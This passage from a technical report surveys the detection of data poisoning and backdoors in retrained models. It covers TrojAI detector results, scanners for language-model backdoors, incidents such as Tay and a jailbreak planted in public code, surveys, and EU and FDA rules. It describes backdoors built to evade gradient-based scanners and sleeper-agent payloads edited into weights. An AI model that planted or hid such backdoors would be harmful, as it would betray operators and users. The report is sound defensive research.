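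Sorting made detection worse in a TrojAI round where the models typically started from pretrained networks. For one type of network, the AUC fell from 1.0 to 0.80. The positions probably already matched across these models, so sorting only discarded information.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. For an image classifier, the search can go as follows:

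1. Choose a possible target class and take a few clean images from other classes.
2. Add the same small patch to each image.
3. Use gradients to adjust the patch until the model assigns most of the images to the target class, while keeping the patch as small as possible.
4. Repeat the search for other target classes.

If a tiny patch can make the model assign almost any image to one class, that class is suspicious. To check for this, the operator needs only a few clean images and doesn't have to know what the trigger looks like.

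Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a small amount. PICCOLO, one of the TrojAI methods, replaces the unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary. It adjusts these probabilities gradually, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words. Its AUC was around 0.9 on 3,839 models.

Speed is a bigger problem here than in weight analysis, because scanning a model with many classes takes many searches. A method called K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. For models that locate objects in photographs, some earlier scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, ten times as long as a whole Composer cycle. ODSCAN, a newer scanner, finished in a few hundred seconds.

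The table compares the best AUC figures that Reese and colleagues give for the two approaches in the later rounds:

| Task | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in photographs | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recognising street signs | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Locating objects in photographs | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
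| Steering an agent through a maze | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Steering an agent, varied mazes | August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Detecting Android malware | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The published figures for trigger inversion cover only rounds in which it worked acceptably, so they probably overstate how well it works. The maze results in that column come from a related method that measures how strongly each input affects the agent's decisions, rather than reconstructing a trigger.

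The two object-location rounds show how much weight analysis can depend on familiar models. The 2022 round used one data set and two network designs, and the best weight-analysis result was 0.96. The 2023 round used several of each, and the best result fell to 0.75. A pipeline that retrains the same design on similar data is closer to the easier 2022 round. The network-traffic result is less encouraging for security products, because both approaches did only moderately better than guessing.

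An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade gradient-based searches for its trigger. These searches work partly because the model's output changes slowly around an input that contains the trigger, which gives the search a wide target. One TrojAI team built an attack called GRASP that makes the output change more sharply there. It evaded gradient-based detection, and the backdoor still worked.

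### Overfitting and weak backdoors

Many of the detectors did well only on the kind of model they were built for. The test teams ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. Several that had done well in their own round did poorly on the other rounds' models, although one group's detectors became more general from round to round. Some early submissions also did very well on the published training models and badly on the hidden ones.

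The detectors worked fairly well on new network designs and data sources, but were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Engineers may change such settings at any time in a retraining loop, and after each change the operator would have to retest the detector on models already known to be clean or tampered with.

Combining detectors helped. In one round, a classifier that used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148. A selection of five did almost as well, at 0.149. Classifiers limited to one team's detectors did worse, with cross-entropies 0.08 to 0.23 higher, which suggests that different methods miss different backdoors.

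Most TrojAI backdoors worked nearly every time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may only need one that works far less often. The test teams therefore ran the detectors on models with weaker backdoors. For question answering, the detectors' typical AUC fell by less than 0.05, even though most of these backdoors were much weaker than the originals.

The result for language models was worse. Four detectors had achieved a perfect AUC on the original 12 test models. On 12 others, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Both sets are very small, so even a perfect score leaves a lot of uncertainty about false alarms. For example, if six of the original models were clean, a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of the six about 5% of the time.

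### Natural trojans

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. If most training photographs of schools include a football pitch and few photographs of military bases do, the model may treat the pitch as a sign of a school. Anyone who noticed this could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans.

They may cause false alarms because trigger inversion searches for the same kind of weakness. In most of the rounds examined, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In some rounds, these models had undergone unusually strong adversarial training. An operator who makes a model more robust in this way may therefore see more false alarms, though the pattern did not appear in every round.

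The test teams also searched for patches that could fool the street-sign classifiers, and found many in both clean and trojaned models. Apart from patches that recreated a planted trigger, no small patch placed on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. A patch's reliability can therefore help distinguish planted triggers from natural ones, but only if the attacker wanted a strong backdoor.

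Another method, Ex-Ray, examines what the patch does inside the network. If the patch turns one class into another using the ordinary differences between them, the method classifies it as natural. This check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

The distinction between natural and planted trojans may matter less for a release gate than it did in the contest. If a new batch of data has taught the model a shortcut that outsiders can exploit, the operator may want to stop the release even if nobody planted the shortcut. The operator would then need more varied data to address a natural trojan, or an investigation of the source if the trojan was planted.

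### Scanning language models

Searching directly for a trigger is often impractical because a language model can receive so many possible texts. BAIT, the most successful trigger-inversion method in TrojAI's language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead. Suppose a model has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence. If the scanner supplies the first word of that sentence after ordinary prompts, the model will often continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations with unusually high probability. In its developers' tests, it averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for earlier methods adapted to the task.

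In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that uses three other signs of a backdoor:

- **Attention and output.** Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next word. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less varied. Many poems could follow a request for a poem, but a trigger may leave only one likely answer.
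- **Memorised poison.** Models memorise some of their training data. When the researchers prompted backdoored models with the special markers that normally structure a chat, the models often produced fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- **Inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a damaged version of it, often activates the backdoor too. In some models, a single fragment of the original trigger was enough.

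The scanner first extracts memorised text, then picks out short passages that might be triggers. It scores them for the three signs and returns a ranked list. It needs only ordinary runs of the model, without further training or gradients, so it should be easier to fit into a short retraining cycle than most trigger inversion methods.

The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, some clean and some with backdoors they had planted. Microsoft describes the false-positive rate as low but gives no figure in its announcement, so it is hard to estimate how many clean releases the scanner would block. The scanner requires access to the weights, which the operator of a retraining pipeline normally has. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and less well when the output varies, such as different pieces of insecure code. It may also miss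 triggers that a developer has inserted to identify a model, and the researchers have not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

BAIT also depends on a fixed response, so both methods are better suited to a backdoor that always produces the same sentence than to one that makes a coding assistant slightly careless. They would probably miss the simple version of the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, which changes a model's preferences without any trigger.

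These limits help explain why Reese and colleagues regard language models as an unsolved security problem despite the perfect scores in their contest. They point out that a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. Banerjee and Aarne also consider methods for inspecting finished models underdeveloped, both those that test behaviour and those that analyse the weights.

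### Comparing a candidate with the previous version

In TrojAI's scenario, a buyer receives a model from someone else and may know nothing about its history. The operator of a retraining pipeline has the advantage of being able to compare a candidate model with the previous version. When the candidate's training starts from the previous weights, the operator can subtract those weights from the candidate's and examine only the changes.

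Reese and colleagues report that detection becomes much easier when models come from a common starting model. One team tested this directly by running the same weight-analysis detector with and without subtracting a reference model:

| Task | Round | AUC without subtraction | AUC with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | August 2022 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Recognising street signs | September 2022 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
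| Locating objects | February 2023 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Steering an agent | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions | August 2023 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Steering an agent, varied mazes | August 2023 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Subtraction helped in three rounds, substantially so in question answering, and made no difference in two. In the hardest round, the detector still performed poorly with subtraction. When the detector also sorted the weights, subtraction lowered the AUC in the question-answering round from 0.91 to 0.81, so the benefit depends on how the detector prepares the data.

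These experiments compared separate models with a reference model, rather than comparing successive releases from one pipeline. The detector also learned from examples of clean and trojaned models. An operator could create similar examples by retraining copies of the previous version, some on ordinary data and some with planted backdoors. In a small test on images of clothing, the detector needed only 20 example models to reach an AUC above 0.95, and it still worked when the test trigger differed from the one in the examples. For a large language model, even 20 extra training runs could be too expensive.

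Training each candidate from new random weights removes backdoors that might survive in the old weights. But subtracting the old weights from the new ones then makes little sense, because the neurons in the two models no longer correspond.

Even with a shared starting point, the operator cannot treat every change as suspicious. A training step usually adjusts most of the weights a little, and real drift in the data may require larger changes. Suppose an ordinary update has length 1, measured as the square root of the sum of squared weight changes, and a backdoor adds a change of length 0.5 at right angles to it. The total length is then √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. If the length of ordinary updates varies by 20% from round to round, a limit on length would not catch the backdoored update, so a detector has to check the pattern of the change as well as its size.

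A poisoned earlier version causes a different problem. Let w be the clean weights, b the change that contains the backdoor and u an honest update. If the previous version was already poisoned and the backdoor survives retraining, the comparison gives

(w + b + u) − (w + b) = u

The backdoor cancels out, so the candidate looks like the result of a legitimate update. If retraining happened to remove the backdoor, the difference would be u − b, and the gate might reject the repaired model because its weights had changed unusually.

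Comparing the candidate with an older, trusted version avoids this cancellation and can also help against slow attacks. Suppose each honest update has length 1 and points in a random direction, while an attacker adds 0.1 in the same direction every time. In one round, the attack makes the update only 0.5% longer. Over 50 rounds, the honest changes partly cancel and reach a length of about 7.1, while the attacker's changes add up to 5. The combined length is about 8.7, 22% more than that of the honest changes alone. Real updates are less favourable to the defender, because lasting drift also pushes the weights in a consistent direction. As with the fixed anchor for a running mean, the older version becomes a less useful reference as the world changes.

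An operator with no trusted earlier version can create a substitute for comparison. One of the more successful TrojAI methods for cases with little data trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model. When the suspect model was trojaned, a statistical test could detect differences between it and its students. Ordinary training examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, which may be why the students do not copy the backdoor faithfully.

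If a check finds a backdoor, returning to a clean earlier version is usually safer than repairing the candidate. In one TrojAI test on street signs, a simple repair that removed some of the weights cut the triggers' success rate to 24%, but it left trojaned models with 71% accuracy and clean ones with 51%. A method that corrected the network's internal activations cut the triggers' success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or higher. Its developers had trained it on 288 models known to be clean or trojaned. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain that a backdoor is completely gone, so an operator who retrains from a repaired model may carry part of the backdoor into every later version.

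## Incidents, industry surveys and rules

Researchers plant the backdoors in detector contests, so operators can't use those contests to judge how often real attackers poison training data or alter weights. For that, they have to rely on incident reports, which are few and often incomplete.

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In July 2026 it contained 68 case studies. MITRE classes 50 as exercises, in which researchers attacked or examined a system to show a weakness, and 18 as incidents. Only two of the incidents involve poisoned training data: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and a flood of altered ransomware on VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files.

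### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users of the forum 4chan encouraged one another to send it abusive messages, and it began to write similar messages to other people. According to the AI Incident Database, Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read.

It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users, though people often cite it as the classic case of data poisoning. PCWorld reported that Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but did not explain how it worked. Many people believed that users typed "repeat after me" followed by a phrase, and that Tay repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase requires no learning. If Tay later used the phrase with someone else, it must have stored something, but it may have done so in a list of phrases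 rather than in a model's weights.

Tay's tweets alone can't show how users' messages affected its weights. A Washington Post journalist noticed several almost identical replies on one subject and suspected that staff had started to edit what Tay wrote. Tay is good evidence that, within hours of release, hostile users will attack a system that learns from them, but it is much weaker evidence about what poisoned data does to weights.

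### Gmail's spam filter

Better evidence that attackers target retraining comes from Google. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

In the SpamBayes experiment, the attacker's messages were always labeled correctly, but the Gmail spammers attacked the labels, which is closer to the "thumbs up" attack on language models. They had an obvious financial motive and kept trying. Bursztein documents the four attempts well but doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter.

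He advises operators to limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply, to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and to release it only if it passes a test on a "golden" reference set of known attacks and normal content. These measures resemble several defences from the research literature.

Bursztein also reports that limits on each account or address have helped create busy black markets in both, so a limit makes an attack more expensive but doesn't rule it out. Bursztein adds that attackers promote innocent people's content, either to cover their tracks or to get those people punished. This is a problem for trust scores, because if a pipeline automatically distrusts whoever seems to benefit from suspicious data, an attacker can use that rule to shut out an honest source.

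### The VirusTotal case

The security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time and code that was between 74% and 98% similar. McAfee's researchers concluded that the sender had used metame, a program that automatically rewrites a file's code, to turn one piece of ransomware into many variants.

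Most of the variants would not run, but several security vendors began to classify them as ransomware. MITRE concludes that the variants poisoned the data sets that models use to recognise this family. This is plausible, since security companies often collect training samples from VirusTotal. But the ATLAS entry gives no references and no measurements of any model before and after the event. It lists the attacker as unknown and gives no motive.

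Dolejš and colleagues labelled working malware as benign, which made their detector miss more attacks. Here vendors made the opposite error, labelling broken files as malicious. A detector trained on those files might learn useless features or raise more false alarms, but there is less reason to expect it to miss real ransomware. The case still shows that an anonymous outsider could get mislabelled files into a feed that many companies use.

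### A jailbreak planted in public code

Banerjee and Aarne describe a more recent case, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. They write that DeepSeek used these repositories to train its R1 large language model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. They cite this as proof that attacks on the integrity of AI systems already happen outside the laboratory.

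If the account is right, one person working alone poisoned a widely used model without breaking into anything. However, the account comes from an article co-written by Pliny, the attacker. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so it is difficult for anyone else to confirm that the model learned the behaviour from the planted text. Comparing R1 with a copy trained without that text would provide much stronger evidence, but only DeepSeek could realistically do this.

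R1 also learned from a fixed dataset rather than from its users. Cursor's Composer still provides the best-documented recent failures of a model that retrains on user reactions, and those failures involved no attacker.

Attackers can also target an assistant's memory, as in the CURATOR experiments. Microsoft calls this "memory poisoning". Researchers have poisoned ChatGPT's memory through a shared document and through an email, and MITRE lists both cases as exercises.

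### Malware in model files and tools

Attackers more often put ordinary malware in the software around a model, as in at least five of the 18 ATLAS incidents. In February 2025, for example, the security company ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that gave an attacker control of the user's computer when loaded. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it needed to read the whole file, and the files were deliberately damaged. The malicious code still ran before the damaged part stopped the file from loading.

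*Data poisoning*, by the security vendor Vectra AI, describes a similar case from May 2026, in which a repository that installed an information-stealing program reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Vectra AI rightly separates this from poisoned training data, since the download would be dangerous even if the weights were sound.

Attackers spent at least seven months exploiting exposed installations of Ray, a program that spreads AI workloads over many machines. MITRE mentions stolen computing power and the risk to valuable information, but no altered models. Such attacks matter to a retraining pipeline because someone who can run commands on a training machine can probably change the data or the weights too.

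*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. The backdoor described in Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) is a hidden way to log in to the victim's computer. It is unrelated to the other kind of backdoor, a trigger in a model's weights.

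Companies sometimes describe a weakness as an attack. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed private registries, which store packaged software, and about 70% of them let outsiders add or change files. The registries held more than 1,000 AI models. Trend Micro calls its case study "a real-world data poisoning attack", but MITRE's ATLAS entry lists it as an exercise. An intruder could have replaced the models, but the entry doesn't identify any that were replaced.

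### Microsoft's research from November 2026

Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 describe what attacks can do, though they too are easy to mistake for incident reports. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses attacks on coding agents through poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. According to the summary, these can make an agent run an attacker's commands, among other malicious activities, but the summary mentions no victims. The experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* demonstrated the same danger in the laboratory with poisoned pretraining data.

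In Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), researchers tampered directly with a capable agent model's weights, editing fewer than ten neurons to give it a hidden payload. They also found that frontier AI agents could detect the unusual edits. This is evidence that an attacker with write access needs neither poisoned data nor a training run, although it comes from an experiment rather than an attack on a real company.

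### Why successful poisoning rarely becomes public

Two of the 68 cases in a catalogue are poisoning incidents. This count may understate how often poisoning happens, because an attack enters the catalogue only if someone notices it, works out the cause and tells the public.

Model poisoning is hard to notice. An attacker who gets past a malware detector leaves a malicious file that investigators can find later, whereas a poisoned model just has slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne point out that poisoned examples become part of what the model has learned and leave no obvious trace. Many victims of a backdoored model would see nothing wrong until an attacker used the trigger, and perhaps not even then.

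Banerjee and Aarne think attacks that lower a model's overall performance are relatively easy to detect. In a retraining pipeline, though, engineers may attribute a fall in accuracy to drift. If retraining on newer data fixes the problem, they have little reason to investigate. A pipeline that deletes old data and models also destroys the evidence of an attack.

A company that finds poisoning may prefer to keep quiet, because publishing the details could embarrass it and help other attackers. There may also be no obvious place to report the attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can exchange information about such attacks.

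A calculation with invented numbers shows how easily attacks could go unreported. If victims noticed one in ten successful poisonings and disclosed one in five of those, only one in 50 would become public. After 50 successful attacks, there would still be a 36% chance that the public had heard of none.

The small number of known poisoning cases is poor evidence of whether attacks are common or rare, since reports would be missing both if no attack had succeeded and if successful attacks had gone unreported. The repeated attempts on Gmail are a better reason for concern than the number of cases in any catalogue.

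### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Twenty-five lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. When asked which attack would affect them most, the 28 organisations chose data poisoning more often than any other. The researchers suggest that the fame of Microsoft's Tay chatbot may explain this, so the answers may reflect publicity more than experience.

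Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). They found that organisations had more defences if they had already faced threats or expected to become a target. Basing defences on past or expected threats could leave a company open to poisoning because it hasn't noticed an attack, though the approach is sensible when attacks are visible.

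The same group later questioned 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). All six attack types they examined could apply to systems in use, but academic studies often gave the attacker information that would rarely be available in practice. That criticism fits several of the retraining experiments, such as those in which the attacker knows part of the private training data. Their *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) collects 32 security incidents from earlier reports and new responses. Many resulted from a failure to follow ordinary security practice.

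Security companies report much higher figures. IO, which sells compliance software, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States in 2025, and 26% said that their organisation had suffered data poisoning in the previous year. Poisoning of a model's training data is so difficult to detect that it is hard to believe nearly 800 organisations had confirmed it. Some respondents probably counted attempts, malicious downloads or planted instructions. Others may have had real cases that they never published, but the survey results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

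HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders for its 2026 threat report. Thirty-one per cent did not know whether they had experienced an AI security breach in the previous 12 months, and 53% admitted withholding a report of a breach for fear of the reaction. The company benefits from alarming results, and "breach" covers much more than poisoning, but these answers support the suspicion that public records are incomplete.

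None of these figures shows how many organisations retrain automatically or what they check before putting a new model into service. Estimating the risk requires both, because a company that retrains once a year after a manual review has a very different problem from one that releases a model every five hours.

### Advice from governments

Most official guidance on poisoning is voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks (AI 100-2) gives companies and regulators a common vocabulary and describes possible defences and their limits, but it does not set a standard that a pipeline must meet.

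In May 2025, the NSA, two other US agencies and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. It groups the risks into weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends tracking where data came from, restricting access to it and repeating risk assessments. It also warns about data sets that consist of web addresses. If a listed domain expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, so a later download differs from what the curators saw. Researchers have shown that they could buy enough expired domains to poison any of ten popular data sets this way. MITRE lists this case as an exercise.

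Following this advice would make many attacks harder, but an operator who follows all of it can still accept a poisoned record from a legitimate user. The guidance also does not specify acceptable rates of false alarms or undetected poisoned records.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act creates legal duties only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in certain products. Most spam filters, malware detectors and coding assistants fall outside this category.

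The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. The Act calls such effects "feedback loops". A hiring model could create one without any attacker if it rejected a group of applicants and the company then retrained it only on the people hired.

Article 15 also requires protection against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning and model poisoning. The Act's definition of "model poisoning" is narrower than NIST's, covering attacks on pre-trained components used in training. A change to the finished weights would still come under the general duty to resist tampering.

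The wording leaves the operator a lot of discretion because it does not specify how clean the data must be or which attacks a release gate must stop. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would have applied to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with final dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

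Under the Act, a substantial modification also normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a system meets the legal requirements. A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider defined in advance and included in the original one. Otherwise, a company that retrained weekly might need a new assessment each time.

Mandatory incident reports will probably reveal only some cases of poisoning. Providers must report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A poisoned model stopped at the release gate would have caused no such harm, although other operators could learn a lot from it.

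### Planned updates to medical devices

US rules for medical devices come closest to regulating the retraining cycle itself. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

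The FDA's guidance, which it finalised for AI software in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. The device must keep its intended use.
- **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the criteria that the new version must meet.
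- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a plan allows monthly retraining of software that looks for broken bones in X-rays, as long as each version finds at least 90% of the fractures in a protected test set. A version that finds 89% can't go into service under the plan, even if last month's version found only 88% of the fractures in the latest hospital data. The limit stays as the FDA approved it, so an attacker can't lower it gradually by poisoning each new batch of training data. If patients or X-ray machines change so much that the test set is out of date, the manufacturer may need to return to the FDA, which is slow but lets a person decide whether to change the standard.

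Such a plan would be less effective against a backdoor, because testing would not reveal it unless some of the test X-rays contained the trigger. The manufacturer would also have to check the source of the data or the weights. The guidance mainly addresses whether updates keep the device safe and effective, rather than hostile training data.

The impact assessment must also consider the combined effect of all planned changes. This requirement would be useful for any retraining pipeline exposed to slow attacks.

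## How complete pipelines are designed and tested

An operator combining the checks from the earlier sections has to decide what order to run them in and what to do when a result is unclear. The table gives one workable order, based on published advice and experiments but not taken from any single paper.

| Step | What it stops | What it misses | If the result is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check signatures and quarantine new data | Altered files, unknown senders | Poison from a legitimate sender | Leave the batch in quarantine |
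| Score the source and the content | Crude or bulk poison | Poison designed to pass, a trusted source that turns hostile | Have experts check a sample |
| Give doubtful data less weight, or reject it | Attacks that need a large share of the data | Backdoors that need only a few records | Keep the data out of training but store it |
| Train in a recorded environment | Undeclared data, altered training code | Poison in the declared data | Repeat the training on another machine |
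| Test the candidate on a reference set from outside the stream | Lost accuracy, slow shifts | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the set | Test on more examples |
| Scan the weights and compare them with the last trusted version | Some backdoors, unexplained changes | Well-hidden backdoors, and any that the trusted version already contains | Retrain without the newest data and compare again |
| Sign the candidate | Swaps after the tests | Anything the tests missed | Do not sign |
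| Release it in stages | Faults that show up in live traffic | Triggers that the attacker saves for later | Stay at the current share of traffic |
| Keep earlier versions | Long-lasting damage | Poison older than the oldest copy | Go back further |

The pipeline should hash each batch on arrival, because a filter's result applies only to the exact data it scored. If the collection software can still write to the folder that training reads from, an intruder can replace a batch after it has passed the filter.

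The operator should hash a model's weights as soon as training ends but sign them only after the model passes its tests. If the training software signs every candidate, the rejected ones also carry valid signatures, and anyone with write access to the model registry could put one into service.

When a check on a candidate model is inconclusive, the safe choice is usually to keep the old model running, as Sadeghian and colleagues' pipeline does when too few labels have arrived. But a malware detector that goes a month without an update will miss new malware. The operator could set a maximum age for the model in service. Once the model reaches that age, the pipeline could retrain using only its best-documented sources, or a person could decide whether to release the candidate.

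### Going back to an earlier version

Recovering from poisoning requires removing the hostile records from the training store as well as restoring old weights. Otherwise, the next round of retraining will poison the model again. The trust scores also need correcting, because a source's good score may be based on batches later found to be hostile.

The operator also needs a copy of the model from before the attack. A pipeline that releases a model every five hours produces 144 versions in 30 days, so if an attack goes unnoticed for a month, keeping only the last ten versions doesn't help. Keeping one version a day would take about 30 files, and restoring one would lose at most one extra day of honest training.

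### Rare poison in a large feed

Suppose a pipeline receives a million records a day, 100 of them poisoned. Its filter catches 95% of the poison and wrongly rejects 1% of clean records, which sounds like a good filter. Each day it has these results:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records | 95 | 5 |
| Clean records | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the rejected records are poisoned, and five poisoned records get through every day. If the pipeline keeps all its data, it will hold 250 poisoned records after 50 days, enough to implant the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. To keep the total below 250 for a year, the filter would have to catch about 99.3% of the poisoned records.

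The filter is much more useful as an alarm. If an expert checks 100 randomly chosen records a day, the chance of finding at least one poisoned record depends on where they come from:

- About 61% if they come from the rejected records.
- About 1% if they come from the unfiltered feed.
- About 0.05% if they come from the accepted records.

After a week of checking rejected records, the chance that the expert has found at least one poisoned record is above 99%, provided the expert can recognise the poison, which is doubtful for attacks like *Phantom Transfer*. One confirmed record can be enough to start tracing the source. The operator can then use provenance records to remove poisoned data from the same source that the filter missed earlier.

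How much a second filter helps depends on whether it catches the poisoned records that the first one misses. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, only one poisoned record would get through every four days, and reaching 250 would take 1,000 days. Together, the two filters would reject about 19,900 clean records a day. However, an adaptive attacker may have designed the five poisoned records that pass the first filter each day to look ordinary, so the second filter may miss them too. If it caught only 20% of them, the total would reach 250 after 63 days instead of 50. Adding a check that uses different evidence, such as the record's origin, will probably help more than adding another that looks at the content.

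### How much data an attacker must control

The figure of 250 comes from one backdoor in one kind of model. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) describes how operators can measure their own pipeline's "resistance point", which is roughly the smallest share of the training data that an attacker must control before the model learns a backdoor.

Nobody can test every possible backdoor, so they use one that is especially easy to learn. A random pattern covers 5% of each poisoned input, and the model learns to give a fixed answer when it sees the pattern. They argue that real attackers would have no reason to use a larger trigger, because patches covering 2% to 10% of an image can fool an untampered model without any poisoning. A realistic backdoor should therefore need at least as much poison as this one. The method has four steps:

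1. Find training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, that give good accuracy.
2. Add the test backdoor to between 0.001% and 1% of the training data, training a separate model at each level. The resistance point is the share at which the trigger's success rate is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
3. Poison twice that share of the data, and search for settings that keep accuracy high but stop the model from learning the backdoor.
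4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

The table converts their percentages into numbers of training items, before and after the search:

| Task | Training items | Accuracy | Poisoned items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 60,000 | 92.7% → 90.5% | 21 → 72 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 162,770 | 92.8% → 91.4% | 50 → 197 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 3 → 16 |
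| Varied photographs (ImageNet) | 1,281,167 | 57.9% → 54.6% | 51 → 128 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 2,490 | 70.2% → 68.9% | 10 → 39 |

Three images were enough to plant the test backdoor in the small-photograph classifier. The new settings raised that number to 16, which is a real improvement but still very few out of 50,000.

More realistic backdoors needed more poisoned images after the search. On the small photographs, the number rose from 97 to 294 for a single-pixel trigger and from nine to 33 for a backdoor with correctly labelled poison. Strengthening the protection by raising the resistance point about ninefold cut accuracy from 89.3% to 74.5%, and raising it about a hundredfold cut accuracy to 46.9%.

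An operator can use the result to set a quota for each account. If the quota is ten photographs, an attacker would need about 20 accounts to supply the 197 photographs that poison the smile detector with the new settings, compared with five accounts before. But if the quota resets every round and the pipeline keeps old data, one account could supply all 197 in 20 rounds. The quota should therefore count all of an account's photographs that are still in the training set.

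In federated learning, the measure is the share of participants the attacker controls. With the small photographs split among 100 simulated users, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4% as the number of attacker-controlled users rose from four to nine.

The resistance point marks the halfway point of the backdoor's success, so it is not a safe limit. An attacker who can try repeatedly might be satisfied with a trigger that works 5% of the time, which would probably take less poison. The measurement also applies to only one size of training set. If the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, attackers may not need ten times as many items when a pipeline's data grow tenfold.

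Settings that better resist poisoning can also reduce accuracy on rare groups. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photographs from the training set, leaving 500, these settings lowered accuracy on cats. This is probably because settings that stop a model from learning from a few poisoned examples can also stop it from learning from a few legitimate ones.

One measurement took 27 training runs, and the search for better settings took 360. Each run on the small photographs takes about nine minutes, so on one graphics processor the measurement takes about four hours and the search about 54. An operator could do this occasionally for a small model, but not before every release.

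### Drone swarms

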